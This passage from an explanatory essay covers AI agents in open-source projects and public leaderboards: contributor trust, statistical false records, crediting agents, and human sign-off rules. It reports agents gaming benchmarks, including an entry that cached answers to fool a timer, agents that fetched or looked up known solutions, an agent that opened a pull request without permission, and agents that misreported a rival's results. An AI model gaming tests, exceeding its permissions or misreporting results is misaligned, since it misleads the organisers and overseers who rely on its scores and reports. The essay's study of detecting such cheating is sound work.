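Chiang concludes from these cases that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. He thinks projects lack review capacity and proper control of permissions. Having a second person examine each release might have helped with xz, and requiring more than credentials, which can be stolen, to publish a package would have helped with Shai-Hulud. Both measures apply regardless of whether the contributor is new or human.

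Checks on newcomers can still help against attackers. Jia Tan was once a newcomer, and if agents do the years of helpful work, an attacker could prepare the same betrayal in dozens of projects at once. Some attackers don't wait to be trusted. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports that an agent called hackerbot-claw tried to get malicious contributions into various projects in early 2026. But a rule that delays outsiders would mostly affect people and agents who mean no harm, and an attacker willing to wait for years would get past it.

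### What a known person adds

In the matplotlib dispute, Shambaugh was more worried about the breakdown of "reputation, identity, and trust" than about AI in open source, according to Mossdorf, who quotes him in *WTF*. He could close the agent's pull request, but he couldn't find its operator to ask for an explanation. The best argument for knowing who is behind an account is that a known person has to face the consequences. Maintainers can ask her what happened and complain to her employer. If they ban her, she can't simply return under another name, which people did at curl. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to outside data, applies this to AI contributions by holding "human developers accountable for their changes", according to Hora and Robbes.

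Verifying the identity behind an account should work well against carelessness, which is much more common than sabotage. Someone who has to explain a bad patch under her own name has a reason to read it before submitting it. Verification should work less well against a government that can give its operative false identity documents. In an attack like Shai-Hulud, knowing the developer wouldn't prevent the theft of her credentials, but the other maintainers could phone her to find out which releases she had made herself.

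Projects don't necessarily need a legal name for this. Some contributors have good reasons to hide theirs, and a copy of a passport could be stolen. A developer who has used the same handle for ten years also has something to lose, and other people know where to reach her. Technical checks can't establish that kind of relationship. Kai Gritun's email to Lawson passed the standard tests for whether a message comes from the address it claims, but those tests can't show whether a person is behind the address. A handle created last week guarantees little, because its owner can abandon it and open another.

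## Whether leaderboard scores remain valid

A valid entry on a public leaderboard follows the contest's rules, beats the previous best by more than luck would explain, and gets about the same score when somebody else runs it. An entry can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. The maintainers can judge an entry without knowing who is behind the account, because they can run the code again and compare the scores, but a matching score isn't enough to make the entry valid. A program that trains on the test answers, for example, breaks the rules but may get the same excellent score every time anyone runs it.

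Leaderboards had invalid entries long before coding agents existed. Agents make invalid entries harder to catch because they let people submit far more entries and are good at finding weaknesses in scoring programs.

### Parameter Golf

In spring 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf, in which people submitted entries as pull requests on GitHub. Entrants trained a small language model to predict web text as well as possible. The model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. OpenAI scored entries in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the test text using the model's predictions. Lower scores were better, and OpenAI's baseline scored about 1.22.

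According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. The vast majority mentioned using coding agents. At the busiest times, hundreds of submissions arrived in a day.

According to *Record submissions*, a guide to the contest's rules, an entrant claiming a record had to beat the best score by at least 0.005 nats and include enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. *OpenAI's Parameter Golf*, by Runpod, the cloud company that supplied the computing, gives the same threshold and adds that three runs were usually enough. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the margin was about 0.0072 bits per byte.

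### Records by chance

In a simple test at the 1% level, an entry that is no better than the current record has a 1% chance of looking better. Among 2,000 such entries, about 20 would look like new records. If 200 arrived in one day, the chance that all of them would correctly fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the maintainers would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one false record that day.

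These figures show that a 1% threshold by itself gives little protection against false records when entries are easy to make. They don't estimate how many false records Parameter Golf had, because many entries were real improvements and many others didn't claim a record.

An agent can also get a lucky score by trying a hundred variants overnight and submitting only the best. If all hundred are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the best will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. A score needs to be only 2.33 standard deviations better to pass a test at the 1% level, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred passes. The maintainers see the submitted entry and its convincing p-value, but don't see that 99 other variants were tried.

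The advantage of reporting only the best run grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of ten runs is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. A maintainer who requires a large enough margin can therefore rule out most lucky results without knowing exactly how many variants an agent tried.

### Margins and fresh seeds

Parameter Golf's margin of 0.0072 was large compared with the noise. *Parameter Golf* (Maine, 2026), an unofficial dashboard by one of the participants, lists three runs of the same recipe with different seeds. They scored 1.1305, 1.1309 and 1.1310, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.0003, though three runs give only a rough estimate. The best of a hundred such runs would beat the average by less than 0.001. Entrants also had to show that their gain exceeded the margin, which is much harder than showing that it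 exceeded zero. Under that rule, hardly anyone could have set a record through lucky seeds alone.

The drawback is that real improvements too small to clear the margin don't count, however many runs support them. An entrant who finds one has to combine it with others until the total is large enough.

OpenAI seems to have applied the rule more loosely than the guide suggests. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results, lists an accepted leaderboard entry that improved on an earlier entry's score of 1.0810 by scoring 1.0798, with a p-value of 0.020. The gain was about 0.0012 bits per byte, a sixth of the margin. Even if OpenAI measured the 0.005 nats per token, the gain would be too small unless the average token was more than six bytes long, which is unlikely with a small vocabulary. The entry may well have been a real improvement. But with a p-value threshold of 0.020 instead of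 0.01, about 40 of 2,000 useless entries would pass instead of 20, and little else would exclude them without the full margin.

Maintainers can also rerun an entry with fresh seeds after the entrant has chosen it. If the entrant picked the luckiest of a hundred equally good runs, the average advantage from luck drops from 2.5 standard deviations to zero. Maintainers have to judge the entry on the new runs alone, because averaging the original run with three new ones would leave a quarter of that advantage in the result.

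Parameter Golf's guide let entrants tune their training settings over many runs but warned that they could be disqualified for searching for lucky seeds. An entrant could hide such a search by leaving the unlucky runs out of the logs, so fresh runs by the organisers are better protection than the rule.

### Limits on feedback from the test data

Rerunning a method with fresh seeds removes luck in training, but it doesn't correct for the method being tuned to the test text. When entrants score thousands of variants on the same text and keep whatever works, they will gradually pick up choices that help only on that text. Every rerun then reproduces the score, but the method does worse on new text.

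The effect is easiest to see in a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits a thousand sets of random answers and gets a score for each. She reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among all the sets. Her combined answers will get about 60% on this test, even though she knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions.

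Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that shows an entrant a new score only if she beats her previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. She would therefore learn nothing from most of the random answer sets. Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed scores stay accurate even when entrants choose each submission based on earlier results. They also tested the method against deliberate attacks and on submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions.

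An entrant can get around the Ladder's protection by opening more accounts, since each one gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that to keep the error within ε when an entrant has M accounts, the organisers need test data roughly in proportion to M/ε³. Ten accounts require ten times as much data as one, and halving the error requires eight times as much. An operator whose agents can register accounts easily could therefore make a Ladder leaderboard unreliable, so the organisers would still have some reason to care who is behind an account.

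Parameter Golf couldn't have used the Ladder, because entrants had the test text and the scoring program, so they could score their own entries as often as they liked. Organisers of a similar contest could keep a second text private and use it only to check the leading entries.

### High scores that broke the rules

Parameter Golf allowed a model to keep learning during the test, but only from text it had already predicted. This is like showing a student the answer to each question only after they have attempted it. According to CodeSOTA's guide to the contest, training on test text before scoring it was cheating.

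Some entrants ran their models over the test text several times. Maine estimates that ten passes improved the score by 0.059 bits per byte, about eight times the record margin. No statistical test would have caught this, since the improvement was large and appeared in every run. In late March, Maine's dashboard of several hundred submissions showed that the organisers had closed nearly every entry that scored below 1.10. His own entry, at 1.1287, moved from ninth place into the top five. These are one competitor's readings of the rules and rankings, but he drew them from public pull requests.

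In March, a score below 1.10 was a good reason for suspicion. Entrants later achieved accepted scores around 1.08 within the rules, so organisers couldn't reject entries just because their scores looked too good and had to find out how each one worked. OpenAI gives an example of an unusual method that turned out to be valid. The entrant had to compress a trained model to fit the size limit and needed sample text to do this accurately, so he had the model write the text rather than using outside text.

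Rule-breaking methods also spread. When an invalid entry scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied its method and developed it further. A newcomer who saw several leading entries using the same method could reasonably assume that the contest allowed it.

OpenAI's staff could not read every submission without delaying the leaderboard, so they used Codex to build a triage bot that monitored new submissions and flagged any that needed human review. OpenAI considers the bot especially important on the busiest days but doesn't report how many invalid entries it missed or how many valid ones it flagged.

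### What it costs to run entries again

OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that each had been a record when it was submitted. It could do this because the contest terms required entrants to send their code, settings, training log, model and a script to run everything.

An entry could use ten minutes for training and another ten for evaluation. Maine paid about $21.52 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, so a run that uses all twenty minutes costs about $7. If 200 entries arrived in a day, running each three times would take 200 machine-hours and cost about $4,300. The organisers would need at least nine such machines running day and night to keep up. Rerunning all 2,000 submissions three times would cost about $43,000, which is little for a contest that offered $1 million in computing credits but far too much for most volunteers.

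Reading the code takes more effort. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand each entry, 200 entries take 67 hours. This explains why OpenAI automated the first look at new submissions. OpenAI also reran only the entries that mattered for the record ranking. According to the guide, OpenAI would verify top entries "over time", so other entrants' agents could copy a score before anyone had checked it.

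An honest entry can also score worse when someone reruns it. On one machine that Maine rented, the same code took between 498 and 592 milliseconds per training step, so a ten-minute run could fit anywhere from about 1,010 to about 1,200 steps. Organisers shouldn't treat a slightly worse score on a slower machine as evidence of cheating.

### Entries that exploited the scorer

Some entries get their scores from a flaw in the scoring program, and organisers who rerun them get the same false scores because the flaw is still there. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation. They distinguish models that find the answer somewhere they shouldn't from models that fool the automatic grader.

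The leading entry in a GPU MODE contest in July 2026 got its fast time by returning stored answers. GPU MODE is a community that runs contests to write fast programs for graphics processors, the chips that also run AI models. The task was eigendecomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a matrix into simpler parts. The leading entry took 1.2 milliseconds and the runner-up took 7.1. Twinkle, an AI agent that works for the programmer Matt Suiche, wrote the leading entry. Twinkle explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that the program solved each problem during an untimed check, stored the answer, and returned it when the same problem came up again with the timer running.

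Every answer was correct, so the automatic checks found nothing wrong. Twinkle's fastest legitimate version took 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The false entry was no longer in the ranking when Twinkle published its account, and Suiche's remaining entry was in 27th place. Twinkle recommends giving the program a new problem for every timed run, so that stored answers are useless.

The organisers of three other contests on the same kind of task found such exploits in 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800), as reported in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues. They then added KernelGuard, which applies fixed rules and rejects times that the hardware couldn't physically achieve. An AI judge looks for exploits that these checks miss, and the organisers turn its most confident findings into new rules that take very little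 computation. After this, the rate was 0.37% (152 of 40,998).

Organisers can count only the exploits they detect, so some of that fall could come from entrants hiding them better. Even the lower rate can distort a leaderboard, because ranking by score moves successful exploits to the top. In a contest with 1,000 entries, four that used exploits could take the first four places.

Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, has had problems with both entrants and their agents. In September 2025 the company OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the best score. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed only five. The organisers believed this was an honest mistake and replaced the score with a footnote. The company soon resubmitted with the correct limits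 and still came first.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes more serious cases. OpenBlock had also hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent. The organisers removed OpenBlock from the leaderboard for this, and the company publicly apologised. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded the test files with its agent, which it called an accident. The organisers removed the entry but invited QuantFlow to resubmit. A third entrant's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several attempts, and the organisers set the scores for those attempts to zero.

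The organisers treat the last case differently because the agent found the loophole itself. If an entrant alters the benchmark to help the agent, they call it cheating and remove the whole submission, but if the agent exploits a loophole, they cancel only the affected attempts. This distinction is sensible because an operator may not know everything an agent did during a long test.

### How often agents exploit benchmarks

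Estimates of how often models cheat on benchmarks vary widely. CAISI's researchers searched their own logs and found that cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the results they examined, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Shetty and Jain (2025), who run a benchmark that tests how well models speed up software, found that 18% of models' attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

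In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a much higher figure from an audit at Cursor, which makes coding tools. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs, the model Opus 4.8 Max looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Scores fell sharply when the auditors sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. The gap between these studies is not very surprising, because the fixes for these bugs were already online, while many other tasks have no answer there.

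Some benchmarks also have weaknesses that an agent could find. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks similar to Terminal-Bench and found that leading models, given only the task description, could pass 323 of them (16%) without solving the task.

Ordinary mistakes in a benchmark can distort a ranking less than exploits do, because a badly written task tends to lower every entrant's score, while an exploit raises only the scores of those who use it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents.

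### Judges, transcripts and appeals

Many organisers now have AI models look for exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for graphics processor programs, uses one to examine all submitted code before it runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested AI judges on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The judges were very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and extra hidden tests improved detection little. Ambiguous cases are harder to judge, and a contest with strong incentives probably produces more of them.

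Automated detection can also reject honest work. In *Reward hacking false positives*, an entrant describes adding a standard speed setting to a program that had passed every test. The contest's system blocked the program from the leaderboard for cheating, even though Claude's review in the same output called it legitimate. This is only the entrant's account, but it shows why contests need an appeals process. Terminal-Bench lets entrants challenge its AI judge's findings and plans to publish the judge so they can check their work before submitting.

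Terminal-Bench also requires a transcript of what the agent did in every successful attempt. Transcripts let people check old results when they learn of a new exploit. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI at NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose users discovered that agents were finding future versions of the code in the projects' history. The benchmark had published the logs of earlier entries, so others could work out how far this had affected the leaderboard.

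CAISI also recommends telling agents exactly what is off limits. Its own instructions for one security test banned looking up additional information, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. An agent that obeyed would have done worse than one that ignored the rule. CAISI now allows the download, and it fails any attempt that gets the right result by a forbidden method.

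### Agents that check entries and spread good ideas

Agents can help check leaderboard entries as well as submit them. For much of Parameter Golf, a participant called notapplica and their coding agent published a running bulletin that explained the leading methods. Other people built review tools that helped less experienced entrants check for rule violations before submitting. Each invalid entry these tools prevented was one fewer for OpenAI's staff to review, though OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

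OpenAI also found that copying was often useful. One of notapplica's own entries combined improvements from two or three earlier ones, then added further changes that made a deeper model work. Strong ideas spread quickly and others refined them, just as rivals on the NanoGPT speedrun built on OpenAI's unauthorised pull request. Agents also made it easier to try unlikely ideas. In a separate Parameter Golf track for experiments, half of the ranked entries beat the baseline of 1.22, and the best reached 1.12.

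Agents can get good results on these contests without exploiting anything. *Auto-research with codex* describes how a GPU MODE entrant used Codex to make a matrix calculation 232 times faster than the starting version.

Saxena and colleagues use agents to repair scoring programs. One agent tries to pass a task without solving it, another changes the scorer to block whatever worked, and a third tests the changed scorer with an honest solution. Without that test, the scorer could come to reject every solution.

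Contests can also give entrants a reason to check each other's work. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, people earn points by finding an input that breaks a rival's program. Each successful input joins the final tests, according to *Every benchmark is broken*, so later programs have to handle it. Most machine learning leaderboards reward only a better score, so an operator with a hundred agents gains nothing by having them look for faults in the current record. If organisers gave credit for a confirmed fault, some of those agents would review entries instead of submitting more.

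## Who may enter a leaderboard and who gets the credit

Other entrants may feel that an agent's entry shouldn't count even when it is valid. Whether their objection is reasonable depends on what the ranking is for.

### What a ranking is for

The NanoGPT speedrun exists to find faster ways of training a model. In early 2025, the front page of *Modded-NanoGPT* gave its official goal as "gotta go fast" and offered publicity to anyone who set a record, "using whatever method you want". The rules covered the data, the loss and some compiler settings, but not who could enter. An agent's entry in a contest like this is a contribution, because everyone can use a recipe that reaches the target loss sooner, and it works equally well no matter who found it.

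Advent of Code, a set of small programming puzzles that Eric Wastl publishes each December, is meant to help people practice. Many people solve each puzzle within an hour, so nobody needs another solution. Wastl advises against solving them with AI, which he compares to sending a friend to the gym and expecting to get stronger yourself. When people race each other on such puzzles, an agent gives its operator an unfair advantage. She moves up the ranking without showing any skill of her own and pushes down people who did the work themselves.

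A leaderboard can also measure AI systems. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about Prime Intellect's experiments, proposes using speedruns to evaluate models, train them and make discoveries. An evaluation tests what the agent can do by itself, so human help invalidates the result. Terminal-Bench removed a company for hiding solutions inside its agent, whereas speedrun entrants may build on any published idea.

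OpenAI wanted its Parameter Golf contest to produce interesting research and to help it find talented people, and it reports that the contest did both. Most entrants used agents, so a good score showed what someone could achieve with those tools, which an employer may want to know. The score would be a poor guide to what the same person could do without them.

### Two agents against the human record

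Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment shows how hard it can be to decide who deserves credit for a record. For two weeks, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) worked on the speedrun's fewest-steps track. Their roughly 10,000 training runs took about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. Opus finished with a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

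The company ran the agents in four rounds:

| Round | What the agents had to work from | Opus | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The benchmark, public records and papers | 3,100 steps | 3,296 steps, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged notes |
| Novelty | The same, but every idea had to pass a novelty check | No improvement on the baseline | No improvement on the baseline |
| Second | Their own earlier work and the ideas from the novelty round | 3,040 | 3,037 |
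| Third | All of that, plus the latest human records | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The agents worked mostly by themselves, but staff intervened about 100 times. Usually they only checked what an agent was doing, but sometimes they stopped it from breaking the speedrun's rules, moved it off a method it was stuck on, or restarted it. One early correction mattered a lot because the agents had missed a written instruction to keep improving on each new record and were aiming only to beat the 3,500-step baseline.

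Opus also kept stopping to ask for directions, and according to Bakouch it was idle about a third of the time. After one of these stops, staff restarted it. It then looked at the speedrun's pull requests again and found Contra-Muon, another entrant's variation on the Muon optimizer, which became part of the record recipe. Nobody had told Opus to use Contra-Muon, but it might not have found the method without the restart.

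The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but in the novelty round, where they had to be original, they wrote up many ideas and couldn't make any of them work. Some of those ideas might have worked with better tuning, because the agents did not always retune the learning rate for a new optimizer before giving up on it. By contrast, when they had access to recent human records, both agents beat the best human entry in a final round that the company describes as an overnight push.

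The human record of 2,990 steps was itself partly based on an AI's idea. OpenAI lists it among the submissions that cite pull request #287, which OpenAI's own model had opened without permission. Opus beat the record by combining that idea with those of the people who had set it.

Prime Intellect removed this overlap in its August experiment by cutting off the internet. Over 153 runs, 18 models had to improve on a 3,290-step baseline without seeing pull requests. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the 2,600 steps claimed in an open human pull request. GPT-5.5, which had reached 2,950 in May, reached only 3,234. It had about a day this time, so the missing human records explain only part of the difference.

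Newer models evidently depend much less on reading the latest entries. But no run in August produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training.

The August runs also suggest some caution about the 60-step lead in May. Two runs of the same model in the same software typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours of work. Opus's recipe did need fewer steps than the human one, but a lead of that size from a single campaign is weak evidence that Opus was a better researcher than the people it beat.

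### How many records credit an AI

The speedrun's original track, which rewards the shortest training time, has a longer history. METR analysed its 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which 36 contributors had set. Four of them credit an AI agent, always beside a human:

- Hiverge, in record 32, improved how the processors share the training work and changed some of the model's internal connections.
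- Locus, in record 60, combined several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster, in record 69, made a low-level program use memory more efficiently.
- Station, in record 72, raised the minimum learning rate and added a stage of training on short texts.

Research teams built all four systems specifically for this kind of work, and none was a general coding assistant like Claude Code. Station also found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled program failed to apply one of its settings without reporting an error.

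METR graded the idea behind every record on a scale from shallow changes, such as a new library version, to breakthroughs, such as Muon. The agents' ideas were shallow or moderate. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because four recent human records picked at random would have looked much the same. METR also could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how much computing power they had used.

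Four records officially credit an agent, so at least four involved AI. If somebody had Claude Code write a faster program and submitted it under her own handle, METR would have counted the record as human.

No comparable figure exists for the months since March. In a later note, METR (2026) counts 82 records by April, and one of Bakouch's slides from July gives 84, but neither counts AI-credited records separately. At least one more AI result came in June, when Recursive (*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, 2026) announced that its automated system had cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Bakouch's slide still gives the record as 1.32 minutes, or about 79 seconds, so this result may not have been on the board by July.

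METR also tested general-purpose models on this track, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what one or two human records achieve. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have merged about 70% of the ideas. The best one came from GPT-5.5, which timed each step, found that the program was slow to load its training text, and reorganised the loading. Others were too brittle to accept, such as a rule that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target.

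The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would help less with other models. This limits the work's value if the speedrun is meant to find methods people can use elsewhere. The leaderboard can't show this limit because a second saved by adjusting a setting counts the same as a second saved by a new optimizer.

### Dividing the credit for a stack of ideas

Every speedrun record starts from the code of earlier ones, and the board lists whoever contributed the latest step. People have always earned records by applying other people's ideas. Of the 31-fold speedup that METR studied, ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mainly by adopting a newly released library. An agent that recombines public methods is doing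 what many human record holders did, so recombining them is not by itself a reason to refuse the agent credit.

Deciding how much credit each contributor deserves is much harder. One method is to remove each ingredient in turn and see how many more steps the run then needs. Prime Intellect did this to remove useless parts from its agents' recipes, and an especially thorough round on Opus's last recipe improved it by about 20 steps. The company thanks Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, for reminding it early on to do such rounds, so some of the 60-step lead may be due to a person's advice.

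Removing changes one at a time is a good way to simplify a recipe but a poor way to divide credit. Suppose two changes each save 25 steps alone but only 30 together, because they do nearly the same thing. NorMuon and MuonEq, two Muon variants that the agents tried, could be such a pair, since they apply a similar rescaling at different points in the calculation. If either change is removed from the finished recipe, the other still saves 25 steps, so each appears to be worth only 5, and together they get credit for 10 of the 30 steps. Giving credit in the order the changes were added gives the first contributor 25 steps and the second 5. Averaging over both possible orders gives each of them 15.

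Crediting each change by how much worse the recipe gets without it can also give out more credit than the total gain. In August, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. If each change adds 5 steps alone but the pair saves 20, removing either one makes the recipe 25 steps worse. The two contributors would then be credited with saving 50 steps in total, when their changes saved only 20.

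Averaging over every possible order solves both problems, but the computing required grows quickly with the number of ingredients. A recipe with ten ingredients has 1,024 possible combinations. Testing each with eight runs, at about 1.4 processor-hours a run, would take around 11,500 processor-hours, nearly as much computing as the whole experiment in May. No contest is likely to do that much testing, and none needs to. A list of what the entrant changed and where each idea came from lets readers trace the credit, even if nobody can calculate exact shares.

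Agents can write such lists, though people should check them. Prime Intellect asked its two agents to thank the speedrun's contributors, and both named many people and methods. Opus wrote that the work of an entrant called nilin on Contra-Muon, Soft-Muon and radial damping "became literally the backbone of my v3 stack". The final recipe used Contra-Muon and radial damping but had Soft-Muon switched off. Neither agent mentioned pull request #287 in its note, although Opus had credited it in the record entry. Both recipes also list a power setting for the learning rate, which looks like the kind of cooldown OpenAI's model had proposed.

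Opus was also an unreliable judge of its rival. It claimed that Codex had never repeated its novelty-round results with different seeds, then admitted its mistake when staff objected. A Claude agent that monitored progress put Codex's best result at 3,027 steps when Codex already had a valid one at 2,949. The monitor left out the 2,949-step run because Codex hadn't formally saved it, but reported Opus's unsaved runs. If one company's agent keeps the records for a contest, the organisers should therefore have someone else check them.

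People also have trouble tracing ideas. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI was sure of only two of the earlier entries that notapplica had drawn on, and listed a third as "likely".

### A result that its owner withdrew

Most people who built on pull request #287 did so after OpenAI had closed it, and they were right to credit it anyway. A citation records where an idea came from, and withdrawing the entry didn't change that. Without the citations, it would have looked as if the later entrants had invented the cooldown themselves. OpenAI doesn't object to the citations, and singles out Opus's as particularly interesting.

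A ranked result is one that somebody has entered and is prepared to defend, and nobody at OpenAI had agreed to enter this one. The speedrun has a precedent for keeping a result visible without ranking it. In early 2025, the maintainers of *Modded-NanoGPT* thought a 2.77-minute run was worth including, but listed it under "notable attempts" because the entrant had broken a rule by changing how the program divides text into tokens.

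### How contests have responded

The speedrun has accepted entries that credit agents and ranked them alongside the others. Parameter Golf restricted entry to eligible participants but let them use agents freely. Its separate track for experiments grouped entries by aim, not by author, and OpenAI chose its three favourites in that track for their technical interest, even if others had scored better. This gives original work, whether by people or agents, a chance against agents that make small changes to the leading entry.

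Wastl dropped Advent of Code's global leaderboard after ten years because it had become a major source of stress, some people had gone as far as attacking the site's servers, and many had wrongly concluded from their times that they were worse programmers than others. He doesn't give AI as a reason, but agents that solve a puzzle in seconds could only make that last problem worse. Advent of Code (2026) again has no global leaderboard.

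Participants can still compete on private leaderboards, where the organizers decide which tools members may use. Members who dislike the rules can leave and start their own board. Wastl also asks people not to combine private results into a new global ranking.

Bakouch plans a benchmark for AI systems with three levels of access: no outside information, research papers only, or everything including the latest human records. This division is useful because the same model can look original or derivative depending on what it could read. Without internet access, a model may still know the answers from its training data. When METR started some agents from record 12, it found that they already knew about later improvements.

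### Separate rankings for people and agents

Separate rankings make the most sense where people compete for recognition or a job. An agent can try ideas all night, and its operator may have far more computing power than anyone else. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the original track, who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total on computing for their records. At the price Maine paid for H100 machines during Parameter Golf, Prime Intellect's 14,000 hours would have cost about $38,000. The two tracks differ, and one of the contributors said that a lack of ideas had held them back more than a lack of computing. But a student with a single processor can't test 10,000 variants, and she could realistically win a ranking limited to people.

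Separate rankings would also show whether people are still improving and which models do well unaided. Readers can't tell either from a list that mixes Opus's record with human ones.

The main objection is that organisers can't police the boundary between human and AI entries, just as maintainers struggle to enforce bans on AI-written code. Many entries also don't fit clearly into either group. All four AI-credited records in METR's analysis also credit a person. In autoresearch@home, a project Recursive used for comparison, several dozen people and hundreds of their agents improve one training recipe together. Even when people and agents enter separately, ideas pass between them, as the one in pull request #287 did.

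An organiser can enforce the boundary by controlling the conditions under which entries are produced. In August, Prime Intellect ran every model itself, in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to the model's own provider, and published records of what each model did. This setup is good evidence that nobody supplied the ideas. An operator who submits an "agent-only" result from her own computer can't offer the same evidence, because she could have steered the agent for weeks. A human-only contest has the same problem and would need something like a supervised room. Private leaderboards can often do without supervision because the members know each other and have little to gain by cheating.

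For an open contest like the speedrun, it makes more sense to keep one ranking and label each entry with the people and agents involved. Entrants can still hide an agent, but they gain less than they would on a separate human board, where they would compete only against people working without one. On a shared board, an entry has the same rank whether or not it lists the agent.

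## Whether a human should have to sign off

A speedrun entry that lists both Claude Code and its operator shows who took part, but the operator may have been asleep when the agent submitted it. A human sign-off rule also requires a named person to approve the contribution and take responsibility for it. Most projects with AI policies require something like this, though the details vary.

### What a person signs off on

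Suppose an agent fixes a crash on dates before 1970. If the operator reads a one-line summary and tells the agent to open the pull request, she has approved sending the patch but knows almost nothing about it. If she also reads the code and works out why it is correct, she can explain it to a reviewer. She may separately certify its origin by stating that she has the right to submit it, which she can do without understanding the date arithmetic. A maintainer signs off on the patch by merging it.

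Under the Linux kernel's documented rules, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by tag and take full responsibility. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), kernel maintainers agreed at a 2025 summit that human accountability was not negotiable and that they didn't want purely machine-generated patches.

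LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, is stricter about whether contributors understand their submissions than about whether they certify them. Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, "Contributors must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before they ask anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has read. The project adopted it after nuisance contributions increased during 2025. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the commit that introduced the policy, also requires a human author to attest that the contribution is worth the time it takes to review, so understanding a patch is not enough to justify submitting it.

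| Rule | Person approves sending | Person reads and understands it | Person certifies its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes | Must review all AI-generated code | Yes, with a Signed-off-by line |
| LLVM | Yes | Yes, and answers reviewers' questions | Must have the right to submit it, but the AI policy asks for no signed line |
| McGugan's policy | No | No | No |

McGugan instead relies on having approved the solution beforehand, so an agent could open the pull request by itself.

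A contributor can remain responsible for code after a maintainer merges it. According to Hora and Robbes, the maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish and themselves responsible for what they merge and release. The uv maintainers also require a person who understands the work, and they ban autonomous agents. Many projects are less clear about who is responsible. Only 122 of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues examined make the contributor accountable, although none states that the contributor isn't.

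The kernel has an additional procedure for bugs that an AI assistant finds. The assistant should try to build a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise it writes a fix, tests it and reports anything it couldn't do. It then leaves the result for a person to review, because "the assistant must never send anything itself".

A company that scans other people's software could have its employees do this review before it reports anything. When curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, curl's team had to sort them. Outside staff could have done some of that work, but they would have known less about how people use curl, which affects whether a bug is also a security hole.

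### The argument for a requirement

The Kyverno maintainers wrote their policy after someone opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. CNCF points out that open source always has a human in the loop, usually a maintainer, and argues that the contributor's side needs one too. The case for making this compulsory has four premises:

- A contribution creates later duties, such as answering reviewers, repairing the code when it breaks and removing anything copied.
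- Only a person or a legal body, such as a company, can bear those duties.
- Sign-off attaches the duties to someone in particular.
- Sign-off costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four claims are true, projects should require a human to sign off. Each claim can be disputed, and the objections weaken the case for some versions of the rule more than others.

### Who has to answer for a change

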